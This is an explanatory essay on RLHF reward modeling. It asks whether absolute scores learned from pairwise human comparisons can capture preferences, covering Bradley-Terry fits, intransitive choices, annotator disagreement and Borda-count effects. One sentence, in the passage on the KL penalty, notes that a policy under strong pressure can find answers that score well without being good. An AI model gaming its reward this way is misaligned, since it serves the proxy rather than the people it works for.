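# Can absolute reward scores represent comparative human preferences?

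## What a comparison says and what a score says

A reward model is trained on human judgments to take a prompt and an answer and return a single number. Developers use the number as a stand-in for human approval. They train a language model to write answers that score highly, or they generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most of the human judgments are comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. But the reward model scores one answer at a time. Researchers disagree about how much such a score can mean when it rests only on comparisons.

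Suppose a user asks for the capital of France. Answer A is "Paris." Answer B adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF uses these two answers to illustrate a comparison, in which a human annotator reads both and prefers B. The same annotator could instead rate each answer on its own. The course's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), gives a five-point scale for this, on which 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful, 3 means acceptable but nothing special, and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. On that scale, A might get a 3 and B a 4.

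The comparison does not show that both answers are correct. If the answers had named Lyon and Marseille, the annotator could still have picked one, perhaps for its clearer wording, and the record would still show one winner and one loser. Lambert warns that the chosen answer in such data is often not correct in any general sense, only better than the alternatives the annotator saw. The comparison also does not show how much better B is. Some projects do ask annotators how strongly they prefer an answer. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but the researchers reduced each judgment to a winner and a loser before training, as most projects do.

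Ratings lose other information. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an NVIDIA dataset with both kinds of judgment, that two answers can each get a 3 for helpfulness while one is still preferable. The two kinds of judgment were closely related in their data, but where two answers had the same helpfulness rating, they still found a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. A rating also depends on what the rater takes the numbers to mean. In the experiments of *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), a language model judged replies both by comparison and on a scale from 0 to 10. The comparisons needed no scale, but for the ratings the researchers had to define one, anchor it on the whole population of replies, and push the model away from the middle, because its ratings otherwise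 clustered between 5 and 7.

### From human judgments to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps that most later work builds on. The researchers started with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to continue text. In the first step, contractors from a team of about 40 wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate those answers.

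In the second step, the contractors ranked between four and nine model-written answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 prompts in this dataset yielded far more pairs than prompts. The researchers then built the reward model from the language model trained in the first step. They removed its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a prediction of the next word, and trained the model to output a single number instead. This kind of reward model is called pointwise because it scores each answer separately, even though the contractors ranked the answers side by side.

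The third step needs no new human judgments. The language model now serves as a policy, the term in reinforcement learning for a rule that gives each possible action, here each possible answer, a probability. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. In its basic form, the quantity that the algorithm maximises is

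average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model at the start of this step, and β sets the price of moving. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy, and a policy under strong pressure can arrive at answers that score well without being good. Ouyang and colleagues also had people rate answers from 1 to 7 for overall quality, but they used those ratings to evaluate the models and trained the reward model on comparisons alone.

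Developers have since added a great deal to this recipe. Lambert describes current training as a series of many stages, including RLHF and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. Human preferences still matter most for qualities that no program can check, such as tone. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. Xing (2026) notes in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that this method keeps the same assumed link between people's choices and differences in reward.

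A pairwise model, which reads two answers together and outputs which is better, would stay closer to the original judgments, but it takes more compute. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on visual generation, notes that a group of G answers needs G scores but G(G − 1)/2 comparisons. For 16 answers, that is 16 scores or 120 comparisons. The researchers also found that the models they tested, especially the smaller ones, often changed their verdict when the order of the two candidates was reversed. A policy trained on such verdicts could receive contradictory rewards for the same pair.

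Reward models are also useful without further training of the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to one prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling also trains the language model on the selected answers. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. The best answer to the fifth prompt scores 0.6, while two answers to the third score 0.9 and 0.7. A developer who keeps the best answer to each prompt keeps the 0.6. A developer who keeps the five highest scores overall takes both answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, which makes sense only if a 0.7 on one prompt is better than a 0.6 on another. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), who describe an earlier NVIDIA dataset of ratings in *HelpSteer2*, object that scores learned from comparisons cannot be compared across prompts, because comparisons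 determine the scores for each prompt only up to an added constant.

### How judgments become numbers

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Almost all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of preferring A to B equals A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is the number e raised to the power of a score r, the formula becomes

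P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of 0 predicts 50%, a gap of 2 predicts 88% and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. The gap equals the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the person prefers A to the chance that they prefer B. For a gap of 1, that ratio is 73% divided by 27%, or about 2.7, and its natural logarithm is about 1.

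Training runs the formula in reverse. Developers have the choices and look for scores that make those choices probable, by minimising the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen answer one point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when it scores them equally, and 1.31 when it scores the chosen answer one point lower.

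The size of the gap therefore depends on how much people agree, and nobody has to state how much better an answer is. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1, since a smaller gap raises the loss on the 73 judgments for A and a larger gap raises it on the 27 against. A slight improvement that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a great improvement that people disagree about.

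Ratings allow a simpler method. If people gave answer y the rating s, the usual loss is the squared error:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)²

Wang and colleagues trained the HelpSteer2 reward models with this squared-error loss on ratings from 0 to 4, with a separate output for each of five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If an answer is rated 3 for helpfulness, the loss is 0.25 when the model outputs 2.5 and 4 when it outputs 1. The loss doesn't depend on any other answer, and the output is in the units of the scale, so a value near 3 means the model predicts that people would rate the answer 3. But squared error treats all the steps on the scale as equal in size, because a one-point error gives the same loss between 0 and 1 as between 3 and 4.

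### Comparative and monadic concepts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) classifies preference as a comparative concept, because it evaluates one item relative to another, and "good" and "acceptable" as monadic concepts, because each evaluates a single item. An annotator who prefers B to A makes a comparative judgment, and an annotator who calls B good makes a monadic one.

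Annotation forms sometimes mix comparisons with judgments of individual answers. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues let annotators choose among six degrees of preference between two answers, or select "Neither response is valid" when both were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. An annotator who chose that option made a monadic judgment about each answer.

Several philosophers have tried to define one of "good" and "better" in terms of the other. Brogan proposed in 1919 that something is good if it is better than its negation, so that peace is good if peace is better than the absence of peace. Chisholm and Sosa proposed in 1966 that something is good if it is better than some indifferent state of affairs, where "indifferent" means neither better nor worse than its own negation. Both definitions need a reference point, and a pair of answers shown to an annotator need not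 include one. Van Benthem instead defined "better" in terms of "good" in 1982. On one of his definitions, x is better than y if x counts as good and y does not when x and y are the only alternatives, which makes "good" itself depend on the alternatives. Van Dalen, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), starts from a logic of "better" and adds operators for good, bad and neutral.

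### What a score might carry

At minimum, a set of scores puts items in order. An ordinal scale records only that order, so the scores 1, 2 and 3 contain the same information as 1, 20 and 400. Best-of-N sampling needs only this order, because it just picks the top answer to one prompt. Preferences fit an ordinal scale only if they are complete and transitive. Complete means that a person can rank any two items or call them equal. Transitive means that someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C.

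Scores may also show how far apart items are, in which case they form an interval scale. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 °C to 15 °C is the same size as the step from 30 °C to 35 °C. The Bradley-Terry model treats scores this way, because a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored item a 73% chance of being preferred wherever on the scale the gap falls. Reinforcement learning also relies on the gaps, since the algorithm averages scores across answers and weighs them against the KL penalty.

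An absolute score also needs a meaningful zero. Length has one, which is why 12 metres is twice as long as 6 metres, whereas the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention. For answers, the useful zero would be the line between acceptable and unacceptable. A developer could then decide whether a user should see an answer from its score alone. A rating scale with worded steps has such a line because somebody wrote it into the instructions.

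Economists had a similar argument more than a century ago. Most had assumed that people choose whatever gives them more pleasure, and that differences in the amount of pleasure influence their decisions. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, and that social scientists should use only the order in which people rank their options. Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, found a way to infer the size of the gaps between options from people's preferences among gambles, on an interval scale with no natural zero. Developers of reward models also infer gaps from choices, but they use how often people's choices conflict.

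Researchers disagree about whether human comparisons can support an order, gaps or a meaningful zero in a reward model's scores. Some hold that comparisons support order and gaps among the answers to one prompt, and that training needs nothing else. Others, including Xing, hold that no score can represent some patterns of human choice. Another objection is that even perfectly consistent comparisons don't establish whether an answer is good enough. A further view is that every judgment, whether a comparison or a rating, assumes an unstated standard.

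## The view that scores are enough

Defenders of pointwise reward models think of scores as being like heights. Two people can be measured separately, and the difference between their heights shows who is taller and by how much. Similarly, the model scores each answer alone, and subtracting one score from another gives the comparison. On this view, it doesn't matter that annotators judged only pairs, as long as the differences between scores reproduce their judgments.

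*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes conditions under which scores would represent annotators' preferences exactly. It assumes that every answer has a fixed value, and that each annotator perceives that value with some personal error and picks the answer that seems to have the higher value. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell-shaped curve, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the choices follow a slightly different model that the psychologist Thurstone published in 1927. In both models the annotator evaluates each answer separately before comparing them, so a reward model should recover one score per answer.

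### When comparisons fit a set of scores

Not every pattern of choices can come from scores. Suppose people prefer A to B with log-odds of 1, which is 73% of the time, and also prefer B to C with log-odds of 1. If scores exist, A is one point above B and B is one point above C. A must then be two points above C, and people must prefer A to C 88% of the time. A figure of 75% or 95% would rule out an exact fit. (Thurstone's model has a similar requirement with slightly different arithmetic, and gives 89%.)

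Xing states the general condition. Write ℓ(A, B) for the log-odds of preferring A to B, so that ℓ(B, A) = −ℓ(A, B). Bradley-Terry scores exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared answers. For three answers, this means

ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) = 0

and in the example the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The result assumes that some chain of comparisons connects any two answers, and that no choice is completely certain, since a probability of 100% has infinite log-odds.

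The proof is short. Suppose first that scores exist. Each of the log-odds is then a difference between two scores, and the sum around the cycle is

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A))

Every score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is zero. The same thing happens in a cycle of any length.

Now suppose instead that every cycle sums to zero. We can give one answer, C, a score of 0 and score any other answer by adding up the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from that answer to C. Every chain from an answer to C gives the same total, so each answer gets exactly one score. If two chains from A to C had different totals, going out along one and back along the other would give a nonzero total. At least one cycle within that round trip would then have a nonzero sum, which contradicts the assumption. One of the chains from A to C goes to B first,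 so r(A) = ℓ(A, B) + r(B), and the log-odds between A and B equal the difference between their scores.

The only free choice in this construction was the score of C. Setting it to 0 gives the scores (2, 1, 0), and setting it to 100 gives (102, 101, 100). Both fit the choices equally well. Doubling the scores to (4, 2, 0) doesn't work, because the predicted preference for A over B would rise from 73% to 88%. So when the condition holds, the choice probabilities determine the scores up to a constant added to all of them.

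Scores are also a compact record. Of the 120 gaps between 16 answers, only 15 can vary independently, and they determine the other 105. When the condition holds, a developer can replace the table of pairs with 16 scores without losing information.

Many preference datasets can't show whether the condition holds. Sun and colleagues point out that annotators typically compare a given answer with only one other. Such a dataset contains no cycles, so some set of scores fits it whatever the log-odds are, and a good fit doesn't show whether scores would also fit the comparisons that nobody made.

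Such sparse data also make it impossible to estimate each answer's score separately. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models, had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models by 2024, or over 26,000 per model. By contrast, a reward model's training data may contain half as many comparisons as answers. The reward model can still score answers because it predicts scores from features of the text, so it can apply what it learns from one answer to similar ones. Sun and colleagues proved that a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss recovers the true gaps between scores as the number of comparisons grows. Their proof assumes that the true scores exist and vary smoothly with the features, and that near-unanimous choices are rare.

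Even a perfect fit doesn't make the scores a measure of what the developer cares about. Xing considers annotators who have a consistent extra liking for certain answers, such as concise ones or ones in a familiar format. If R(y) is the value they would give an answer after full consideration and b(y) is the extra liking, the scores

r(y) = β × R(y) + b(y)

fit their choices exactly, where β stands for how sharply they notice differences in value. The log-odds still sum to zero around every cycle, but wherever the extra liking outweighs the difference in value, the worse answer gets the higher score.

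### A consistent order with inconsistent gaps

Transitive preferences are not enough for scores to exist. In an example from Xing, most people prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C. The log-odds of these preferences can be 0.4, 2 and 0.4 respectively. The order is consistent, but the log-odds around the cycle sum to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, and they must sum to zero for scores to exist. That would require log-odds of 2.4 for A over C.

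A developer can still fit Bradley-Terry scores to these choices. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C.

| Comparison | Share of people who prefer the first answer | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 47% |
| A or C | 60% | 73% |
| B or C | 88% | 75% |

The fitted scores put B above A, although A wins a majority against both B and C. This is because the best fit reproduces each answer's total share of wins. A's two shares add up to 120%, while B's 40% against A and 88% against C add up to 128%, so B's large win over C outweighs its loss to A. Xing attributes such data to some differences being easier to notice than others. C may have an obvious flaw, while A's advantage over B may take careful reading to find.

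Someone who thinks scores are enough can argue that a small violation of the condition does little harm, because scores that nearly fit will predict nearly the right choices. We then have to measure how far real votes depart from the condition, and votes from Chatbot Arena do depart from it.

### Why training can ignore the prompt constant

Annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt, so no chain of comparisons connects the answers to one prompt with the answers to another. A developer could therefore add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any predicted comparison between answers to the same prompt. For example, the developer could add 100 to the score of every answer about the capital of France and leave all other scores alone.

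Best-of-N sampling isn't affected, since adding 100 to all N candidates leaves the same one on top. For reinforcement learning the point takes a short calculation. Let π be the policy, π_ref the starting model and β once more the price of moving away from it. For one prompt x, the policy with the highest average score after the KL penalty is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that this policy is the best one, substitute it into the objective, which then becomes

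β × log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*)

Z(x) does not depend on π. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the maximum is at π*.

Adding a constant c to the score of every answer to the prompt doesn't change the policy, because it multiplies both each answer's term and their sum Z(x) by exp(c/β), and the two factors cancel. If A, B and C are equally probable at the start and β is 1, the scores (2, 1, 0) and (102, 101, 100) both lead to a policy that writes A 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%. The gaps between scores do matter, because the odds of writing A rather than B are the starting odds multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). In this example, the odds that the policy writes A rather than B equal the odds that people prefer A to B.

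Direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, depends on the same cancellation. Solving the formula for the score gives

r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β × log Z(x)

A developer can easily compute the ratio in the first term, because a language model assigns a probability to any given answer. Z(x) is out of reach, since it is a sum over every answer the model could write. But Z(x) has the same value for all answers to the prompt, so the last term is a prompt constant, and it drops out of any difference between two scores. For a chosen answer A and a rejected answer B, the loss is

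loss = −log σ(β × log(π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)) − β × log(π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)))

If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the difference inside σ is about 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that people prefer A. The method assumes the Bradley-Terry model, so it also makes the same compromises when no scores fit. Training on the three answers in the table would raise the probability of B by a larger factor than that of A.

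Both methods therefore work without the missing constant. Developers need it only for other purposes, such as deciding whether a single answer is good enough to show to a user.

### Whether order alone would do

Sun and colleagues ask for even less than correct gaps. They argue that developers use a reward model to find good answers, and that for this it only has to rank answers correctly. If r is the true score and r̂ the learned one, they require for any two answers that

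(r̂(1) − r̂(2)) × (r(1) − r(2)) > 0

so that both scores put the same answer ahead. Any transformation that keeps the order is then harmless. The Bradley-Terry loss trains a model to predict how often people will prefer one answer to another, which they consider a harder task than the job requires.

Developers can't observe the true order, so they have to train on the choices of annotators who make mistakes. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators are more often right when the true gap is larger, and prove that a model which agrees closely enough with the annotators will also mostly agree with the true order. The guarantee is weak at realistic levels of error. In one version, if the model agrees with annotators on 99.5% of comparisons, and the annotators are right at least 97% of the time on almost all pairs, the model is guaranteed to order only about 70% of pairs correctly. No model could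 predict the labels of error-prone annotators that well, so support for training on order alone has to come from experiments.

One alternative to Bradley-Terry is an ordinary classifier. Developers split each comparison into two training examples, one answer labeled "won" and the other labeled "lost". The classifier learns to predict the label from the prompt and one answer, without seeing the other answer. Its predicted log-odds of winning serve as the score. Because the classifier doesn't need pairs, developers can use almost any standard machine-learning method, including decision trees.

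The classifier estimates an answer's chance of beating a typical opponent. If all answers to a prompt face the same range of opponents and the Bradley-Terry model holds, a better answer has a higher chance of winning, so the classifier ranks the answers correctly. The score itself still depends on how strong the opponents are. An answer with a Bradley-Terry score of 1 wins 73% of the time against opponents that score 0 and 27% of the time against opponents that score 2. In the example with the inconsistent gaps, the classifier would make the same mistake as the Bradley-Terry model, since A wins 60% of its comparisons overall and B wins 64%.

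Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs. They used six language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to generate answers to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. An existing reward model replaced human annotators. The researchers treated its scores as the truth and added errors to the labels, more often for close pairs, so that between 5% and 38% were wrong. They then used each newly trained reward model to pick the best of 500 answers to each test prompt, and checked the picks against the original model's scores.

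The classifiers generally picked better answers than the Bradley-Terry models, and their performance fell less as labeling errors became more common. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The conference version, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), adds two more direct measures, including how often a reward model's pick beat the median answer. The classifiers were again generally ahead.

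These results support the argument for best-of-N sampling, but they don't carry over to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Squaring the scores (2, 1, 0) to get (4, 1, 0) preserves their order. But with β at 1 and equal starting probabilities, it raises the best policy's probability of writing A from 67% to 94%. A developer who uses this kind of training therefore needs the gaps between scores to be right.

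Information about gaps can also come from sources other than disagreement between annotators. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses signs of how strong each preference is, such as how long an annotator takes to choose, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. Some annotators are faster than others at everything, so the method ranks comparisons by speed only within groups where speeds are comparable, such as the choices of one annotator. It then trains the scores so that faster choices correspond to larger gaps. When a group contains a single comparison, the loss is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss.

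In tests with simulated annotators, the method matched the Bradley-Terry model's performance with 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, a ranking of comparisons by strength determines the scores up to a linear transformation, which leaves the zero point and the size of the unit open. So comparisons can provide information about the gaps between scores even without an assumption like Bradley-Terry about how often people's choices conflict. The simulations assume that preference strength and response speed are related, but real response times also depend on things like the length of the text.

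### Comparisons between answers to different prompts

If the prompt constants are undetermined only because annotators never compare answers to different prompts, developers could ask for such comparisons. An annotator might see an explanation of photosynthesis and a cover letter, each with its prompt, and decide which response is better. One such comparison connects two previously unconnected groups of answers, leaving one free constant instead of two.

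Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to compare only answers to the same prompt, and they expect comparisons across prompts to help in practice. Two answers that the same model writes to the same prompt are often similar in quality, and annotators make more mistakes on close pairs. Sun and colleagues calculate that if the true values of the answers to a prompt follow a bell curve with a certain spread, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly. Doubling the spread raises the figure to 77.8%, the same as doubling the annotators' sensitivity would. Pairs from different prompts differ more in quality on average, partly because models answer some prompts better than others, so their labels should be more accurate.

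The experiments supported this. With 40,000 comparisons, reward models trained on pairs from different prompts selected better answers than those trained on pairs from the same prompt, for both datasets, all six language models and all three kinds of reward model. To find out why, the researchers scored ten answers to each prompt and built two artificial datasets, one pairing the two middle-ranked answers and the other pairing the best with the worst. Training on the middle-ranked pairs often produced reward models that were no help in selecting answers, and comparisons across prompts improved the results substantially. With the best-and-worst pairs, comparisons across prompts offered much less benefit but did no evident harm. Randomly chosen answers to the same prompt differed in score about as little as the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that ordinary preference data have the same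 weakness.

These experiments differ seriously from human annotation because the simulated annotator was a reward model, which gives every answer to every prompt a number on one scale. It could always rank the explanation against the cover letter, whereas a person may have no settled view on which is better. The experiments therefore show that comparisons across prompts are useful if annotators already have a common scale, but not whether people have one. The test used best-of-N sampling, in which all the candidates answer the same prompt, so it also didn't measure whether the scores were comparable across prompts.

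A recent method for image generation avoids this difficulty. Reward models for images judge both how attractive an image is and whether it matches the prompt, and they usually train on pairs of images for the same prompt. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added about 37,000 pairs in which one image comes with two prompts, only one of which describes it correctly. Attractiveness depends only on the image, so it cancels out of the difference between the two scores, just as a prompt constant cancels out of an ordinary pair. The reward model can lower its loss on these pairs only by checking the image against the words.

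The resulting model predicted human preferences about as well as the best existing reward model, and it was better at choosing images with the right objects, numbers and positions. When it picked the best of 50 images from one generator, 64.5% of its picks passed a test of these details, compared with 62.4% for the next best reward model. Each of the added pairs had a factual answer, so nobody had to decide whether a good picture of a dog is better than a good picture of a bridge. The example shows that what a score difference measures depends on what the two items in a pair have in common, and that developers have some control over what it measures.

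### Preference as a difference in degree

A similar idea appears in philosophy. In *Value Relations*, Rabinowicz (2011) revises his earlier account, which defined preferring x to y as being disposed to choose x rather than y, a disposition that concerns both x and y. The new account starts from attitudes such as liking and admiring, which he groups together as "favouring". Each of these attitudes concerns one thing and has a degree. To prefer x to y is to favour x more than y.

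One reason for the change is transitivity. A person could be disposed to choose x over y, y over z, and z over x, though this may be irrational. But nobody can favour x more than y, y more than z, and z more than x, because the meaning of "more than" makes it transitive. On the new account, then, preferences are transitive by definition.

Rabinowicz mostly leaves aside how to measure degrees of favouring. He remarks that measuring them may require comparing attitudes with each other, but adds that the attitudes themselves would still not be comparative. A defender of reward models would say something similar about annotation, that developers use comparisons to measure how much people favour each answer on its own.

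His account supports reward scores only up to a point. It doesn't require degrees to be numbers, and where only the order matters, he is willing to treat degrees as interchangeable if they produce the same order, much as Sun and colleagues do with scores. But he also allows pairs with no order at all. People admire both Isaac Newton and Mother Teresa, but in such different ways that the two admirations may be neither equal nor one greater than the other. A reward model can't represent this, since two numbers are always either equal or one greater than the other.

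The account must also assume that how much someone favours a thing stays the same across comparisons. Suppose an annotator thinks less of answer A after reading a more thorough answer B, but not after reading a vague answer C. The annotator then favours A to a different degree in each pairing. Each preference is still a difference in degree, but preferences from different pairings can form a cycle.

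Van Benthem defines "better" by what counts as good within a given set of alternatives, so whether an option is good depends on what it is compared with. An annotator who picks A over B has in effect called A good and B not good when only those two are considered. Sun and colleagues train their classifier on such judgments without showing it the other option in each pair.

This lets us define "better" in terms of "good", but we can't recover "good" from "better". Suppose A is good next to B, A is good next to C, and B is good next to C, so the ranking is A, then B, then C. When all three are considered together, either A alone or both A and B might be good. The ranking is the same in either case, so we can't use it to determine which is true. The definition also needs a rule for how verdicts in different contexts must relate. Without one, A could be good next to B, B good next to C, and C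 good next to A.

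## The view that some preferences fit no score

If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce their choices, because C's score would have to be both lower and higher than A's. Critics of pointwise reward models argue that human comparisons contain such cycles, as well as milder patterns in which the order is consistent but the gap between A and C doesn't equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. A reward model trained on such comparisons still gives every answer a score, and the scores alone don't show that they fit the comparisons badly.

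These patterns can arise in three ways. One person may choose in cycles. Several people may each be consistent but form a cycle when a developer pools their judgments. And people may examine some pairs of answers more closely than others, which can distort the scores even when the majority is right about every pair.

### Cycles in one person's choices

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described a reasonable-looking rule that leads to cycles. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable, so when two candidates' IQ scores differ by 3 points or less, she hires the more experienced one. Suppose X has an IQ of 120 and six years of experience, Y has 123 and four years, and Z has 126 and two years. She prefers X to Y and Y to Z for their experience, but Z to X for intelligence. An annotator follows the same kind of rule if they pick the more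 accurate answer, but choose the shorter one when both seem about equally accurate.

Tversky tested the idea with five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, and each one after it added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, so the odds of neighboring gambles looked much alike. From 18 Harvard undergraduates, Tversky selected eight whose choices in a first session suggested a cycle. Over the next five weeks, each of them chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair.

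One student chose the larger prize in 75% to 85% of the choices between neighboring gambles, but chose the better odds 85% of the time when comparing the two ends of the series. The majority choices of six of the eight students contained cycles, and in Tversky's analysis the violations of transitivity were statistically significant for five. When he explained transitivity to the students afterwards, they were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it. Tversky wanted to find out whether reliable cycles could occur, so he chose both the gambles and the students to make them likely. His results therefore don't show how common cycles are.

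Later researchers disputed even the narrower finding. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne corrected an error in the statistical test and found significant violations for only one student. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) raised the more basic objection that a person's order of preference can be consistent at every moment and still change over time. They imagine a professor who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer. From nearest to farthest, the places are A, B, C on Monday, B, C, A on Wednesday, and C, A, B on Friday. Over many weeks, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Her choices form a cycle, although her order on any given day is consistent.

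Changing orders can't explain every pattern, however. Someone who prefers A to B on 90% of occasions and B to C on 90% must have both preferences at once on at least 80% of occasions, and on those occasions must prefer A to C. In general, a person whose order is consistent at each moment satisfies

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

for any three options. Six of Tversky's eight students exceeded this limit somewhere, but Regenwetter and colleagues found only one whose choices exceeded it by more than chance could explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they had not selected in advance, using three sets of gambles. One student significantly exceeded the limit, in two of the three sets, and nobody else did in any.

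Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) defend a version of Tversky's conclusion in *Violations of transitive preference*. They reanalyzed his data and four replications, with 116 participants in all. In Tversky's own data, they found strong evidence that three of the eight students exceeded the limit. They calculate that earlier Bayesian analyses of the replications found strong evidence of this for about a quarter of the participants. At least one of these replications selected its participants as Tversky did, so the share in the general population is probably lower. In four other studies of gambles, Birnbaum (2010) found that very few people showed the cycles predicted by a rule closely related to Tversky's.

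Some apparent cycles are mistakes. *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings* (2022) reports that 8% of 2,223 triples were cyclic when people compared motives in pairs, and that 2.6% were cyclic when the same people put ages, heights and weights in order. Ages, heights and weights can't form real cycles, so the second figure suggests how often people make mistakes in such a task.

The psychologists' dispute matters less for reward models than it might seem. The professor never has a cyclic preference, but a developer who recorded her choices but not the day she made each one still couldn't represent them with scores.

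### Cycles from consistent people

The professor's three days can just as well be three annotators. Each ranks the same three answers consistently, but they disagree:

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each two-to-one majority has log-odds of ln 2, or about 0.69. The log-odds therefore add up to about 2.08 around the cycle, but they would have to add up to zero for any scores to fit exactly. The best-fitting scores are all equal, since each answer wins one comparison and loses one by the same margin. The reward model then predicts an even split for every pair, although each pair splits two to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785 as a problem for majority voting.

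A developer can't tell from the pooled comparisons where the cycle came from. The same figures would result if all three annotators had cyclic preferences and each followed them two-thirds of the time. The developer could tell the two cases apart by recording who made each judgment, or by asking annotators to rank all three answers at once. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, cite a related result by Qin and colleagues that developers cannot identify different types of annotators from pairwise choices alone and need rankings of three or more answers.

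### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean any information that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. It can include the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator followed, or a momentary lapse of judgment. Siththaranjan et al. proved that when a developer pools judgments in this way, the Bradley-Terry scores rank answers by their Borda count.

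An answer's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred when paired with each of the other answers. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. The best-fitting scores rank answers by Borda count if the developer has plenty of data and collects every pair equally often. This is because the best fit reproduces each answer's total share of wins. If A has a higher score than B, the model predicts that A does better than B against every third answer and wins their direct comparison more than half the time. A's predicted total is therefore higher than B's, and so is its actual total.

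Suppose three of five annotators rank the answers A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although three of the five annotators think A is the best answer. This may be reasonable, since nobody ranks B last. But A would come first if the developer removed C from the data. The three annotators who favor A could also put it first by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would make the Borda counts 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives annotators who understand the procedure an incentive to misreport their preferences.

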